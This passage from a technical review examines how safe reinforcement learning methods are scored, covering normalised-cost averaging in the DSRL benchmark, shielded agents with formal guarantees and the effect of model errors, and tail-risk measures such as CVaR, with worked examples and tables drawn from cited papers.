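with a small constant added to both parts so that the formula also works for a limit of 0. A policy passes if the score is at most 1. With a limit of 25, A would score 0.04 and B 0.02. C's certificate leaves room for any score from 0 to 2, and only a test could settle whether it passes.

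Earlier studies had tested agents at a single limit. Liu and colleagues wanted to know how well algorithms adapt to stricter or looser requirements, so they tested at three limits: 20, 40 and 80 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. They compared this to the area under a curve, which other fields use to summarise performance over many settings in one number. Each published figure is an average over 180 episodes, from three limits, three training runs and 20 test episodes per run.

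Liu and colleagues put safety before reward, so researchers first remove the methods that fail the safety threshold, then rank the rest by reward. Reducing a method's normalised cost further once it is below 1 doesn't improve its rank, which prevents a method from winning through extreme caution. CPQ, one of the seven methods they tested, had by far the lowest normalised cost on MetaDrive, 0.06, but its reward was below the minimum on the benchmark's scale. BC-Safe, which imitates only the recorded episodes that met the limit, had a cost of 0.58 but ranks higher because it received more reward.

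### When averaging changes the verdict

Suppose a policy ignores the limit and has an average cost of 15 at every limit. At limits of 10, 20 and 40, it scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. These scores average 0.875, so the policy passes, although it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. Any policy whose cost is the same at all three limits passes if that cost is at most 17.1, the harmonic mean of the limits. For limits of 20, 40 and 80, the highest passing cost is 34.3.

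A method that produces a different policy for each limit can pass or fail in stranger ways.

| Average cost at limits 10, 20 and 40 | Normalised costs | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15 | 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 | 0.875 | Pass |
| 18, 18, 18 | 1.8, 0.9, 0.45 | 1.05 | Fail |
| 19, 10, 20 | 1.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.97 | Pass |
| 10, 20, 44 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.03 | Fail |

The method in the third row reaches nearly twice the strictest limit but passes because it stays well within the others. The method in the fourth row meets two limits exactly but fails because it exceeds the loosest by a tenth. Few operators who had to meet a limit of 10 would prefer the third method to the fourth.

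Whether a method passes can also depend on which tasks are averaged. In their main results, Liu and colleagues list three representative MetaDrive tasks, on which BC-Safe scores 0.14, 0.21 and 3.25. The average is 1.2, so BC-Safe fails. Their full results cover the same policies on all nine tasks, and the average falls to 0.58, so BC-Safe passes. It is well within the limit on eight tasks and far above it on one, a difficult road with sparse traffic, so the result depends on how many easier tasks are averaged with that one.

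A third average, over training runs, can also hide a failure. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an average normalised cost of 0.65 for its method on the task CarGoal2, with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three training runs. Costs cannot be negative, and three values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.58, so at least one run must have produced a policy that broke the limit of 1. Someone who trains the method once and deploys the result gets a single policy, which may break the limit even though the average does not.

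### Recent scores

DSRL remains the usual test for offline methods. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method, B2R, meets the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks when results are averaged over three limits. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same protocol to test RCDT. Keswani and colleagues test their method, FOCAL, at a single limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other suites, and it meets the limit on all 26 tasks they chose. The table compares the results on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with those of CDT, the best-balanced method that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023.

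| Method | Source | Tasks | Limits | Average reward | Average normalised cost | Tasks above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Liu and colleagues | 21 | 20, 40, 80 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 12 |
| B2R | Su and colleagues | 21 | Three per task | 0.42 | 0.73 | 2 |
| RCDT | Bai and colleagues | 17 | 20, 40, 80 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 4 |
| FOCAL | Keswani and colleagues | 9 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0 |

The last two columns can't be read as a ranking from worst to best. Bai and colleagues left out the four tasks in which a robot has to press buttons. If RCDT's normalised cost on those four averaged more than about 1.2, its average over all 21 tasks would be above 1. CDT scored about 1.6 on them in 2023, so the omission could matter. B2R's average of 0.73 includes scores of 2.14 and 1.90 on two tasks in which a car drives in circles. In *DexDICE* (2026), too, the method's average cost is within the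 limit in all three suites, but it passes only 31 of the 38 tasks.

FISOR, an older method that appears in two of these papers, shows how much the choice of tasks can change a score. Its average on Safety-Gymnasium is 0.39 according to Keswani and colleagues and 3.81 according to Bai and colleagues. Most of the higher figure comes from four circle tasks, with scores between 10 and 18, that Keswani and colleagues did not include. On the seven tasks that both papers cover, FISOR passes in both, but Keswani and colleagues report the higher average, 0.38 against 0.12. The different cost limits are a likely reason for the remaining difference. A policy whose cost stayed the same would score 3.4 times as high at a limit of 10 as it would averaged over limits of 20, 40 and 80.

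The limit also explains much of the gap between two scores for CDT on CarButton1, a button task with a car. CDT scores 1.6 in the 2023 tables and 7.05 in those of Keswani and colleagues. At a limit of 10, a score of 7.05 means an average cost of 70.5. If CDT's cost in 2023 was the same at all three limits, 1.6 corresponds to a cost of about 55. The cost may therefore have risen by less than a third, even though the score more than quadrupled.

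Even with the same tasks and limits, two laboratories can reach opposite verdicts on the same method. Bai and colleagues retrained CDT with the public code and recommended settings. On PointPush2, where a robot pushes a box, they got a normalised cost of 1.69, against 0.65 in 2023. On PointGoal1, they got 0.78, against 1.12. These results are comparable in JCGM's sense, or close to it, but neither table gives the uncertainties needed to calculate whether they are compatible.

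Other recent papers use DSRL's tasks with further changes to the scoring. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit of 10 for every task so that the methods it tests are compared fairly, but its scores cannot be compared with averages over three limits. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (March 2026) cites DSRL's metrics, but the formula in its appendix is different. It subtracts the minimum cost and divides by the range from minimum to maximum. If costs range from 0 to 200, the limit is 20 and a policy's average cost is 50, DSRL's formula gives 2.5, which is well above the passing threshold of 1. The other formula gives 0.25, which looks like a pass to anyone who expects 1 to be the limit.

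### An average for methods that aim at zero

DSRL judges methods by their average cost, even those that aim to prevent every violation. FOCAL, for example, estimates from which states a policy could still avoid all future violations. It learns to seek reward in those states and to reduce violations elsewhere. During training, any cost above zero counts as a violation, but the test allows an average cost of up to 10 per episode on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. FOCAL passes on CarButton2 with a score of 0.91, which corresponds to an average cost of 9.1.

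Keswani and colleagues follow the standard protocol so that readers can compare FOCAL with earlier methods, and they say that their results show safety under DSRL's criterion rather than at every state. This is reasonable for a single paper, since a new measure would have left them without published scores to compare with. But if every author does the same, nobody will test whether methods that aim for zero violations achieve that.

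The pass mark can favour the less cautious of two such methods. On CarButton1, FISOR has a normalised cost of 0.26 and a reward of −0.02, while FOCAL has a cost of 0.72 and a reward of −0.01. Both pass, so FOCAL ranks first because its reward is 0.01 higher, even though that difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either result and its cost is almost three times as high. On these figures, FISOR would be the better choice when each unsafe step matters.

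Small tests add to the problem because they can miss rare bad episodes. Keswani and colleagues ran 60 episodes for each task, 20 for each of three training runs. A test of that size would have a 55% chance of including none of policy A's bad episodes (0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55). In that case, A would get a perfect score of 0, while B would score about 0.05 at a limit of 10. A would look safer than B by average cost, although its true expected cost is twice as high.

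Methods with formal guarantees are also evaluated by averages. Under assumptions about the data and the prediction errors, Su and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that an episode stays within its budget, but their results table contains only averages. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) likewise judges its certified procedure on 15 DSRL tasks by whether the mean cost is within the budget. A better test would check the guarantee itself, which takes a different kind of experiment.

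### One policy against three

The protocol with three limits also differs by method. Bai and colleagues use one trained policy per dataset at all three limits for plain imitation, BC-Safe, CDT and RCDT. CDT and RCDT take the remaining cost budget as an input, so a user can set a new limit without retraining. Bai and colleagues train a separate policy for each limit when a method's training depends on the limit, as with FISOR and CPQ.

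The same column of scores therefore contains averages for one policy and averages for three. A method that trains three policies can specialise each to one limit, while a single policy that takes the limit as an input has to learn all three behaviours. Plain imitation receives no information about the limit, so it can't act more conservatively at 20 or use the looser limit at 80 to earn more reward.

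The fairer treatment depends on what the user needs. A factory with one fixed safety limit loses nothing by training for it, and would rather see only the result at that limit. An operator whose requirements change from site to site would value a policy that adapts, which is the ability Liu and colleagues wanted to measure when they introduced several limits. Averaging the three scores hides the result at the factory's limit and doesn't show that one adaptable policy can replace three others. Publishing the scores separately, with the number of policies used to produce them, would give both users the information they need without extra testing.

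### Scores from different benchmarks

Dividing by the limit removes the unit from the score but does not give results from different suites a common reference. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym both have a task in which a car circles inside a safe region, and Liu and colleagues describe the definitions as almost identical. CDT exceeds the limit in the two Safety-Gymnasium versions, with scores of 1.73 and 2.53, but stays within it in the Bullet-Safety-Gym version, with 0.95. CPQ scores 2.29 and 2.69 in Safety-Gymnasium and 0.33 in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps, which may make training harder.

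Episode length also affects the score. For example, a policy that is unsafe in 5% of its steps has an average cost of 50 in episodes of 1,000 steps. With limits of 20, 40 and 80, it scores 1.46 and fails. In episodes of 200 steps, its cost is 10, and with limits of 10, 20 and 40 it scores 0.58 and passes. The score falls because the episodes are a fifth as long but the limits are only halved.

Safety Gym's normalised violation and DSRL's normalised cost are easy to confuse because both use 1 as a reference point. In Safety Gym, a score of 1 means that an agent is as far above the cost limit as one trained without any constraint, while in DSRL it means that the agent is exactly at the limit. If unconstrained PPO has an average cost of 75 and the limit is 25, an agent with a cost of 50 scores 0.5 in Safety Gym and 2 in DSRL. Converting between the two scales requires the limit and PPO's cost,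 and works only for agents above the limit, because all others score 0 in Safety Gym, whether their average cost is 1 or 24.

Part of this variety was deliberate. Ray and colleagues built the cost function into Safety Gym but let users set the limit, because they thought a system's designer should decide what level of cost is acceptable. *Certified Safety Curation* publishes average costs before dividing by any limit, so readers can apply their own limit to every method in the table, as long as all the costs come from the same version of the same environment.

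## How are methods with hard guarantees tested beside methods without them?

A benchmark that measures rule violations during a test gives the same score to a policy proven never to break a rule and to one that happened not to break it during the test. Researchers who work on such proofs therefore run their own tests. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 papers on methods with a hard guarantee. As long as a method's assumptions hold, an agent trained with it breaks no safety rule during or after training.

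The guarantee comes from a checker between the policy and the robot. For each proposed action, the checker uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to compute every state the action could lead to under disturbances up to a stated size. It approves the action only if every one of those states is safe and has at least one action it could approve next. An agent that starts in such a state therefore never runs out of approved actions. The checker may reject safe actions, but if its model is right, it never approves an unsafe one. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the policy is, so it holds from the first step of training.

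### One action, corrected

Suppose a robot stands 0.30 m from a line it must not cross. Its action is the distance to move in the next step, from 1 m backwards to 1 m forwards. In the checker's model, the slippery floor can make the robot slide up to 20% further than commanded. The policy proposes to move 0.60 m forwards. This could carry the robot 0.72 m, so the checker rejects it. The longest safe move forwards is 0.25 m (0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30), and every move backwards is safe. After any of these safe moves the robot can stand still, so it always has a safe next action.

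What happens next depends on the method:

- Action replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposal. It can draw one at random, here anything from 1 m backwards to 0.25 m forwards, or use a failsafe controller, which here would stop the robot.
- Action projection picks the safe action nearest to the proposal, which is 0.25 m forwards.
- Action masking restricts the choice in advance. If the policy chooses from a list of actions, the mask removes the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range to fit inside the safe one. Their formula keeps the centre of the range fixed, so 1 m either way becomes 0.25 m either way, and 0.60 m becomes 0.15 m. The robot also loses the option of backing away quickly, although that would be safe.

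### The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues

Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a simulated quadrotor drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone moves only in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one that chooses from a list of actions. All the methods used the same set of safe states, so a difference in results could not come from a better checker.

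The experiments also varied whether, after a correction, the agent learned from the action it had proposed, that action with a penalty, the action the robot actually carried out, or a combination of the last two. This gave 11 checked variants for each algorithm, plus an agent with no checker. Each was trained with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone, and the final results cover 30 test episodes.

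No checked variant had any violations. On the pendulum, the unchecked agents also scored 0.00 for violations in the final test, and most rewards were close to −0.07 with or without a checker. The methods differed more on the drone. The table shows average rewards for agents that learned from their own proposals, and values nearer to zero are better. The numbers in brackets are intervention rates, the share of steps in which the checker changed the action.

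| Algorithm | Violations, no checker | Reward, no checker | Random replacement | Failsafe replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 (0.23) | −0.27 (0.27) | −0.31 (0.47) |
| PPO, list of actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 (0.02) | −0.34 (0.41) | −0.34 (0.46) |
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 (0.12) | −0.26 (0.05) | −0.25 (0.26) |
| SAC | 0.96 | −0.88 | −0.15 (0.05) | −0.21 (0.17) | −0.20 (0.52) |

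The violation figures are probably shares of steps rather than episodes, because a yes-or-no result for each episode would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 at a mean of 0.94, and the published one is 0.01. All the checked variants did well with DQN, earning rewards between −0.15 and −0.05. Of the methods in the table, masking did best with TD3 (−0.16) and worst with continuous PPO (−0.43). Averaged over the five algorithms, random replacement earned more reward than projection or masking.

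### What remains to compare when every count is zero

Violation counts can't rank methods that all have zero violations, so these methods are compared on reward and on how often the safety checker intervenes. Both can differ widely between agents with the same perfect safety record. In one drone test, PPO chose actions from a list and the checker replaced unsafe choices with random safe ones. An agent that learned from penalties had a reward of −0.11, and the checker almost never had to intervene. An agent that learned from the corrected actions had a reward of −0.42, and the checker replaced its choice in 82% of steps.

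The intervention rate also gives a rough idea of how much a system's safety depends on its checker. If the checker failed, the first agent would probably behave much as before, while the second would carry out all the actions that the checker used to reject.

However, the rate isn't defined the same way for every method. Masking rejects no actions, so Krasowski and colleagues calculate its rate from the average size of the safe action set during an episode, relative to its size when the system is in balance. Masking's rate of 0.03 with TD3 therefore isn't comparable with random replacement's 0.12. Even for replacement and projection, the rate counts a tiny correction the same as a complete reversal.

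### Two kinds of zero

One unchecked agent, PPO with a list of actions, also scored 0.00 for violations on the drone, and it earned a better reward than most checked agents. But this score is much weaker evidence of safety than the proof for the checked agents. Even if all 30 episodes were free of violations, they would show only, with 95% confidence, that the violation probability is below about 9.5%. The proof covers every disturbance up to the assumed size and every state the agent can reach from a verified start, including states that the 30 episodes never visited.

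But the proof guarantees zero violations only in the model. In the drone task, the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set that the checker assumed, so the measured zero shows that the software carried out the proof correctly but gives no information about a drone in stronger wind. Krasowski and colleagues write that the model has to cover all safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, and that provably safe methods are not applicable where no such model exists.

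The robot near the line shows what can go wrong. Suppose it really slides up to 40% further than commanded, instead of 20%. Projection's move of 0.25 m can now carry it 0.35 m, over the line. The masked move of 0.15 m carries it at most 0.21 m, and the failsafe stop is still safe. A random replacement can cross only if it is longer than about 0.21 m, which happens in 3% of draws. All four corrections had a perfect record under the right model, but projection has no margin for error because it puts the robot on the edge of the safe set. (Krasowski and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem, as small numerical errors could make projected actions unsafe.)

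Whether the guarantee holds also depends on the direction of the model's error. If the robot slides less than the model predicts, the checker is stricter than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) shows formally that safety can hold even when the true dynamics lie outside the model's uncertainty set, if the model errs on the pessimistic side. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a safety layer with a wrong model intervened too much when the error was in one direction and missed imminent failures when it was in the other.

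### A checker with a slightly wrong model

In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) measured how much a model error reduces safety. The experiments used robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Before the robot carries out a plan for the next half second, a filter runs the plan in an exact copy of the simulator. If the plan would break a rule, for example by pushing a bystander object more than 5 mm, the filter tries 15 other plans from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all of them are unsafe, it also tries two short retreat movements.

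With an exact copy, the filter raised the share of episodes without a violation from 70.5% to 94.0% on a set of household tasks called LIBERO-10. There is no proof that it would prevent every violation, since sometimes every available plan is unsafe. Bolla then gave the filter slightly wrong positions for the objects the robot was not touching. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 34% of the gain on LIBERO-10 and 70% on another set of tasks, LIBERO-Spatial. The LIBERO-10 figure is uncertain because its interval overlaps the result for exact positions.

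The median error was a poor predictor of how much of the safety gain was lost. A system that estimated positions from camera images had a median error of only 0.56 mm for bystander objects. Yet the filter kept 6.5 percentage points less of the safety gain with these estimates than with random errors of about the same median, because some of the camera system's errors were far larger. At a quarter of the decisions, the bad estimates made it look as if a rule had already been broken, which stopped the filter from detecting a new violation. A filter in that condition rarely intervenes, so a low intervention rate can also mean that the filter is failing to detect violations.

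Model errors don't always do this much harm. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built its checker from a model that the agent learned as it went along. In most environments, there were about as many violations as with a checker built from the true model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the learned model's uncertainty in the checker and proves that, with high confidence, the agent is safe in the true environment. This guarantee is weaker than certainty, but its assumptions are easier to meet.

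### Checked agents beside cost-constrained ones

The unchecked agents in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark had no safety training. Methods that limit expected cost, such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, provide a harder comparison. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares both with a checker that learns its model of the system's dynamics during training. The checker allows an action only if it predicts that a simple backup controller could then return the system to a verified safe region.

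The table shows four of the ten tasks. Each cell gives the measured probability of staying safe at the end of training, averaged over five runs, with the return in brackets. The second column is the lower limit from Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem, which applies only to the checked agent.

| Task | Guaranteed | Checked agent | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving cart with a pole | 0.98 | 1.000 (30.7) | 0.980 (152.0) | 0.811 (171.0) |
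| Car on a hill | 0.90 | 1.000 (91.3) | 0.995 (−30.4) | 0.884 (73.2) |
| Robot and obstacle | 0.98 | 1.000 (22.9) | 0.939 (15.3) | 0.000 (34.2) |
| Hopping robot | 0.90 | 1.000 (1,000) | 0.976 (1,005) | 0.000 (624) |

On the cart task, CPO's measured safety equals the level that the theorem guarantees for the checked agent, and its return is five times as high. On the hopping robot, CPO's measured safety is above the guaranteed level. The checked agent's own measured safety is 1.000 on all ten tasks, so comparing CPO's test result with the checked agent's guarantee would wrongly suggest that CPO was at least as safe. The checked agent did have some violations earlier in training, while its model was still poorly calibrated.

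The hopping robot also shows why the intervention rate should be reported with the return. The checker intervened at every step, so the score of 1,000 came entirely from the backup controller. That score equals the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps, which suggests that the robot stood still.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares checkers with CPO on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. A checker that simulated each action followed by a fallback manoeuvre allowed no violations during training in any of five runs. A checker that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some, though fewer than CPO or plain SAC. The checked agents earned at least as much reward as the others, so there is no sign that the lack of violations came from a failure to learn.

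### Should guarantees and averages share a table?

Goodall and Belardinelli concede that the comparison has an "assumption and guarantee mismatch". The checked agent starts with a backup controller and a verified safe region, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian start with no information about the system. Two other methods require the exact dynamics, so the researchers removed the disturbances and sensor noise from their tests, which made the tasks easier.

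One could go further and argue that guarantees and averages should never be listed in the same table. As Oh and colleagues emphasise, a limit on expected cost allows rare disasters. Policy A, for example, meets Safety Gym's limit despite its rare bad episodes. If any failure is unacceptable, a low average does not make up for the lack of a guarantee, and listing the two together may lead readers to trade one for the other. The table is also unfair to CPO, which was not designed to prevent every violation.

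The argument for putting both kinds of method in one table is that someone who needs a controller has to choose one anyway. Without a common table, they will probably compare numbers from separate papers, which is worse. The guarantee may also depend on a model that nobody has checked against the real machine, in which case test results are the only evidence about the machine itself. I find this argument more convincing as a case for comparing measured results than for merging them with guarantees into one safety score.

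### A report in two parts

A report could keep the two apart by giving the guarantee first, with its assumptions, and then the measured performance of every method in the same test. For the hopping robot, it might look like this:

| | Checked agent | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee** | | |
| What it limits | Chance of any unsafe state in 1,000 steps | Expected cost |
| Level | At most 0.10 | A limited excess over the cost threshold |
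| Main assumptions | Working backup controller, start in the verified region, well-calibrated model, nearly Gaussian predictions | Accurate cost estimates at each update |
| **Measurement** | | |
| Probability of staying safe | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Return | 1,000 | 1,005 |
| Steps with an intervention | All | No checker |

The first part has to come from the theorem, because a method's name can mislead. *ProSh* (2025) describes a "shield", a common word for a checker, but its guarantee only limits expected cost. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that their agent avoids states from which failure is inevitable. But the proof ignores randomness in the environment, and in their experiments the agent still had some violations, although fewer than other methods. The first part should also give the evidence for each assumption.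 Goodall and Belardinelli, for example, tested whether the model's predictions were close to Gaussian and found that most were, with some failures on the cart task.

The same separation helps with methods that have no checker. *SafeExplorer* (2026) gave CPO a budget of 0.05 for falls by a walking robot, and CPO ended up at 0.96, about 19 times the limit. A table that listed only the budget would have made CPO look very safe.

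*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a useful standard. It tests its own method and seven others on 10,000 episodes each and reports the largest violation as well as the share of safe episodes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) separately counts episodes that end with neither a violation nor a finished task, which would reveal a robot that stays safe by standing still. The tests should also include runs in which the checker's model is deliberately wrong by a stated amount, such as a floor twice as slippery as the model assumes.

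## What does an average cost hide about severity, duration and timing?

A robot can spend 100 of an episode's 1,000 steps in a hazard zone by entering once and staying for 100 steps, or by entering ten times for ten steps each. Either way, the episode has a total cost of 100, has a cost rate of 0.1 per step, and counts as one violating episode. The consequences may still be very different. If the zone is hot and the motors fail after 50 steps of continuous heating, only the long stay destroys the robot. If each entry risks hitting someone at the edge of the zone, the ten short visits are about ten times as dangerous.

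### The longest unsafe stretch

Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), a measure from 2024, separates the two episodes. Let M be the largest number of unsafe steps in a row in an episode. Then

EMCC = E[M],

the average of M over episodes. M is 100 for the single long stay and 10 for the ten short visits.

Whether policy A or B has the higher EMCC depends on how the unsafe steps in A's bad episodes are grouped, which the example has not yet specified. B's bad episodes contain one unsafe step each, so its EMCC is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the 100 unsafe steps in each of A's bad episodes are consecutive, A's EMCC is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0. If they fall into ten separate stretches of ten steps, it is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. A's cost rate is twice B's in both cases, but in the second case A's EMCC is a fifth of B's, so the two measures rank the policies in opposite orders.

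EMCC depends only on the longest run of unsafe steps in each episode, so an episode with one ten-step run scores the same as an episode with ten of them. It also doesn't measure how bad each step is, which severity scales in tests of language models are meant to capture. Because EMCC is still an average over episodes, it equals 1.0 both when one episode in 100 has a 100-step run and the rest have no unsafe steps, and when every episode has a single unsafe step.

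### The worst tenth of episodes

Two measures common in finance describe the rare disasters that a limit on expected cost allows. Let Q(u) be the quantile function of the episode cost S, meaning the smallest cost that at least a share u of episodes do not exceed. For the worst share α of episodes, the value at risk (VaR) and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) are

VaR = Q(1 − α),

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ Q(u) du, from u = 1 − α to u = 1.

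VaR is the cost at the threshold of the worst fraction α of episodes, and CVaR is the average cost within that fraction. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of A's episodes consists of the 1% that cost 100 and another 9% that cost nothing, so A's CVaR is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Every episode in B's worst tenth costs 1, so B's CVaR is 1.

| Worst share α | VaR of A | VaR of B | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
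| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

CVaR favours B at every level. VaR gives a tie, then favours A, then B, because it excludes costs beyond its threshold.

The exact definition of CVaR matters when many episodes have the same cost. Some people loosely describe CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the VaR. For A at α = 0.1, the VaR is 0, so every episode would qualify and the average would be 1.0. Averaging only the costs *above* the VaR would give 100. The integral gives 10 because it covers exactly the costliest tenth of the episodes.

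Policy C's certificate determines its VaR at α = 0.1 but not its CVaR. With 99% confidence, at most 5% of its episodes contain a violation, so at least 95% have zero cost and the VaR is 0. The CVaR could be anything from 0 to 0.05 × 1,000 / 0.1 = 500.

Expected cost also sets limits on CVaR. The worst share of episodes costs at least as much as the average episode, and it cannot account for more than the whole cost, so

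E[S] ≤ CVaR ≤ E[S] / α.

A policy whose average cost exactly meets Safety Gym's limit of 25 can therefore have a CVaR anywhere from 25 to 250 at α = 0.1. To guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 by limiting only the average, a designer would have to lower the limit to 2.5.

### Tail costs of standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured CVaR at α = 0.1 for algorithms that limit expected cost. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes in Safety-Gymnasium and averaged the ten highest costs. The table gives their results for PointGoal1, with a budget of 25 and three or four training runs per algorithm.

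| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO has the lowest average cost and is the only algorithm within the budget, but three of the other four algorithms have a lower CVaR. The gap between CPO and FOCOPS is small and may disappear with more training runs. The difference in how costs are spread across episodes is much clearer. The worst tenth of episodes accounts for about 73% of CPO's total cost (0.1 × 139 / 19) and about 23% of TRPO-Lagrangian's.

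On PointPush1, a policy trained with a penalty on its predicted tail cost had an average cost of 20 and a CVaR (the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes) of 204. Allowing for rounding, that is the highest CVaR possible with an average of 20, so practically all the cost came from that tenth of the episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is within the budget, and none of the policies in the table qualifies. They then tried four stricter kinds of constraint. On PointGoal1, returns fell towards zero as the penalties grew, while CVaR stayed above about 130. On tasks where a simulated animal or walker must keep below a speed limit, several methods achieved both a safe tail and a high return. Safe episodes with high returns were frequent in the speed-limit tasks and rare or absent in the navigation tasks. They present this as an association, because at least one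 method controlled the tail on each speed-limit task and none did on any navigation task.

Whether a policy counts as tail-safe also depends on the level α. Under a budget of 25, Policy A is tail-safe if α is 0.04 or more and unsafe if α is lower. There is no agreed level. Tetteh and Fleming note that an earlier study reported CVaR for the worst half and the worst quarter of episodes, on modified tasks with 400 steps and a budget of 10.

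Tail measures need more data than averages do. In a test of 100 episodes, A has a 37% chance of having no bad episodes and a measured CVaR of 0. It also has an 8% chance of having three or more, which would put its measured CVaR at 30 or higher and fail it, although the true value is 10. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes training on CVaR for a similar reason, which is that the learning signal comes from only a small fraction of runs.

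Assuming a bell-shaped distribution does not solve the problem. A's episode cost has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9.95, and a Gaussian with those values has a CVaR of about 27 at α = 0.01, while the true figure is 100. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* also found that the Gaussian assumption underestimated risk in its experiments. It relies instead on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution and implies

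VaR ≤ mean + standard deviation × √((1 − α)/α).

For A at α = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1 + 9.95 × 9.95 = 100, the cost of a bad episode. The tester still has to estimate the mean and standard deviation, and if the test contains no bad episodes, both estimates will be zero.

### Swings and recovery during training

Timing also matters across a whole training run. Suppose one run has a cost of 25 in every episode, and another alternates between long periods at 0 and equally long periods at 50. Both have a cost rate of 0.025 per step. Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate as a measure of harm in training, but they concede that it doesn't capture such swings and that the unstable run is clearly less desirable.

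OmniSafe's *Case Study* describes swings in cost by the largest violation and by how often the cost stays below the limit. But its plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which is a strange choice for a study of extremes. The same filter would make A look perfectly safe by removing every bad episode, since a cost of 100 is almost ten standard deviations above A's mean.

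*CSPO* uses violation frequency, the share of training epochs whose average cost exceeds the limit. It also proposes a measure of recovery called time to safety, which is the number of epochs between the average cost rising above the limit and returning to it. This doesn't measure how long a robot takes to leave a hazard zone. An epoch in these experiments has 20,000 steps, so a recovery time of 3.1 epochs on PointGoal is about 62 episodes of 1,000 steps.

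The paper also proposes an algorithm, likewise called CSPO, which adds a correction to the training update whenever the cost is over the limit. Compared with five other algorithms on nine tasks, it recovered fastest on six and had the fewest violations on five. The table shows results for two of the tasks, averaged over five training runs.

| Algorithm | Violations, PointGoal | Epochs to recover, PointGoal | Violations, Humanoid | Epochs to recover, Humanoid |
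|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 66 | 3.1 | 101 | 4.9 |
| APPO | 116 | 4.1 | 135 | 4.2 |
| CUP | 98 | 9.3 | 36 | 6.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 112 | 7.1 | 140 | 9.7 |

On PointGoal, CSPO is best on both violations and recovery time. On Humanoid, the order of CSPO, APPO and CUP by violations is the reverse of their order by recovery time. If violations count epochs over the limit, dividing them by the recovery time gives a rough number of separate excursions. On PointGoal, that is about 21 for CSPO and 16 for PPO-Lagrangian, so CSPO probably went over the limit more often but came back sooner.

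These results deserve some caution because the same researchers designed the algorithm and the measures, and the algorithm's correction acts directly on what the recovery measure tracks. The paper's main results also cover eleven other algorithms, but its table of recovery times and violation counts includes only five of them. One of the six left out, EPO, ended training on Humanoid with an average cost of 13, well under the limit of 25 and below CSPO's 18, so it might well have had fewer violations than CSPO. Recovery time still describes something that the cost rate misses, and an independent test of all twelve algorithms would show how far CSPO's advantage extends.

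### More measures, more winners

| Measure | A | B | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1.0 | 0.5 | B |
| Violation probability | 0.01 | 0.5 | A |
| VaR, worst 10% | 0 | 1 | A |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 | 1 | B |
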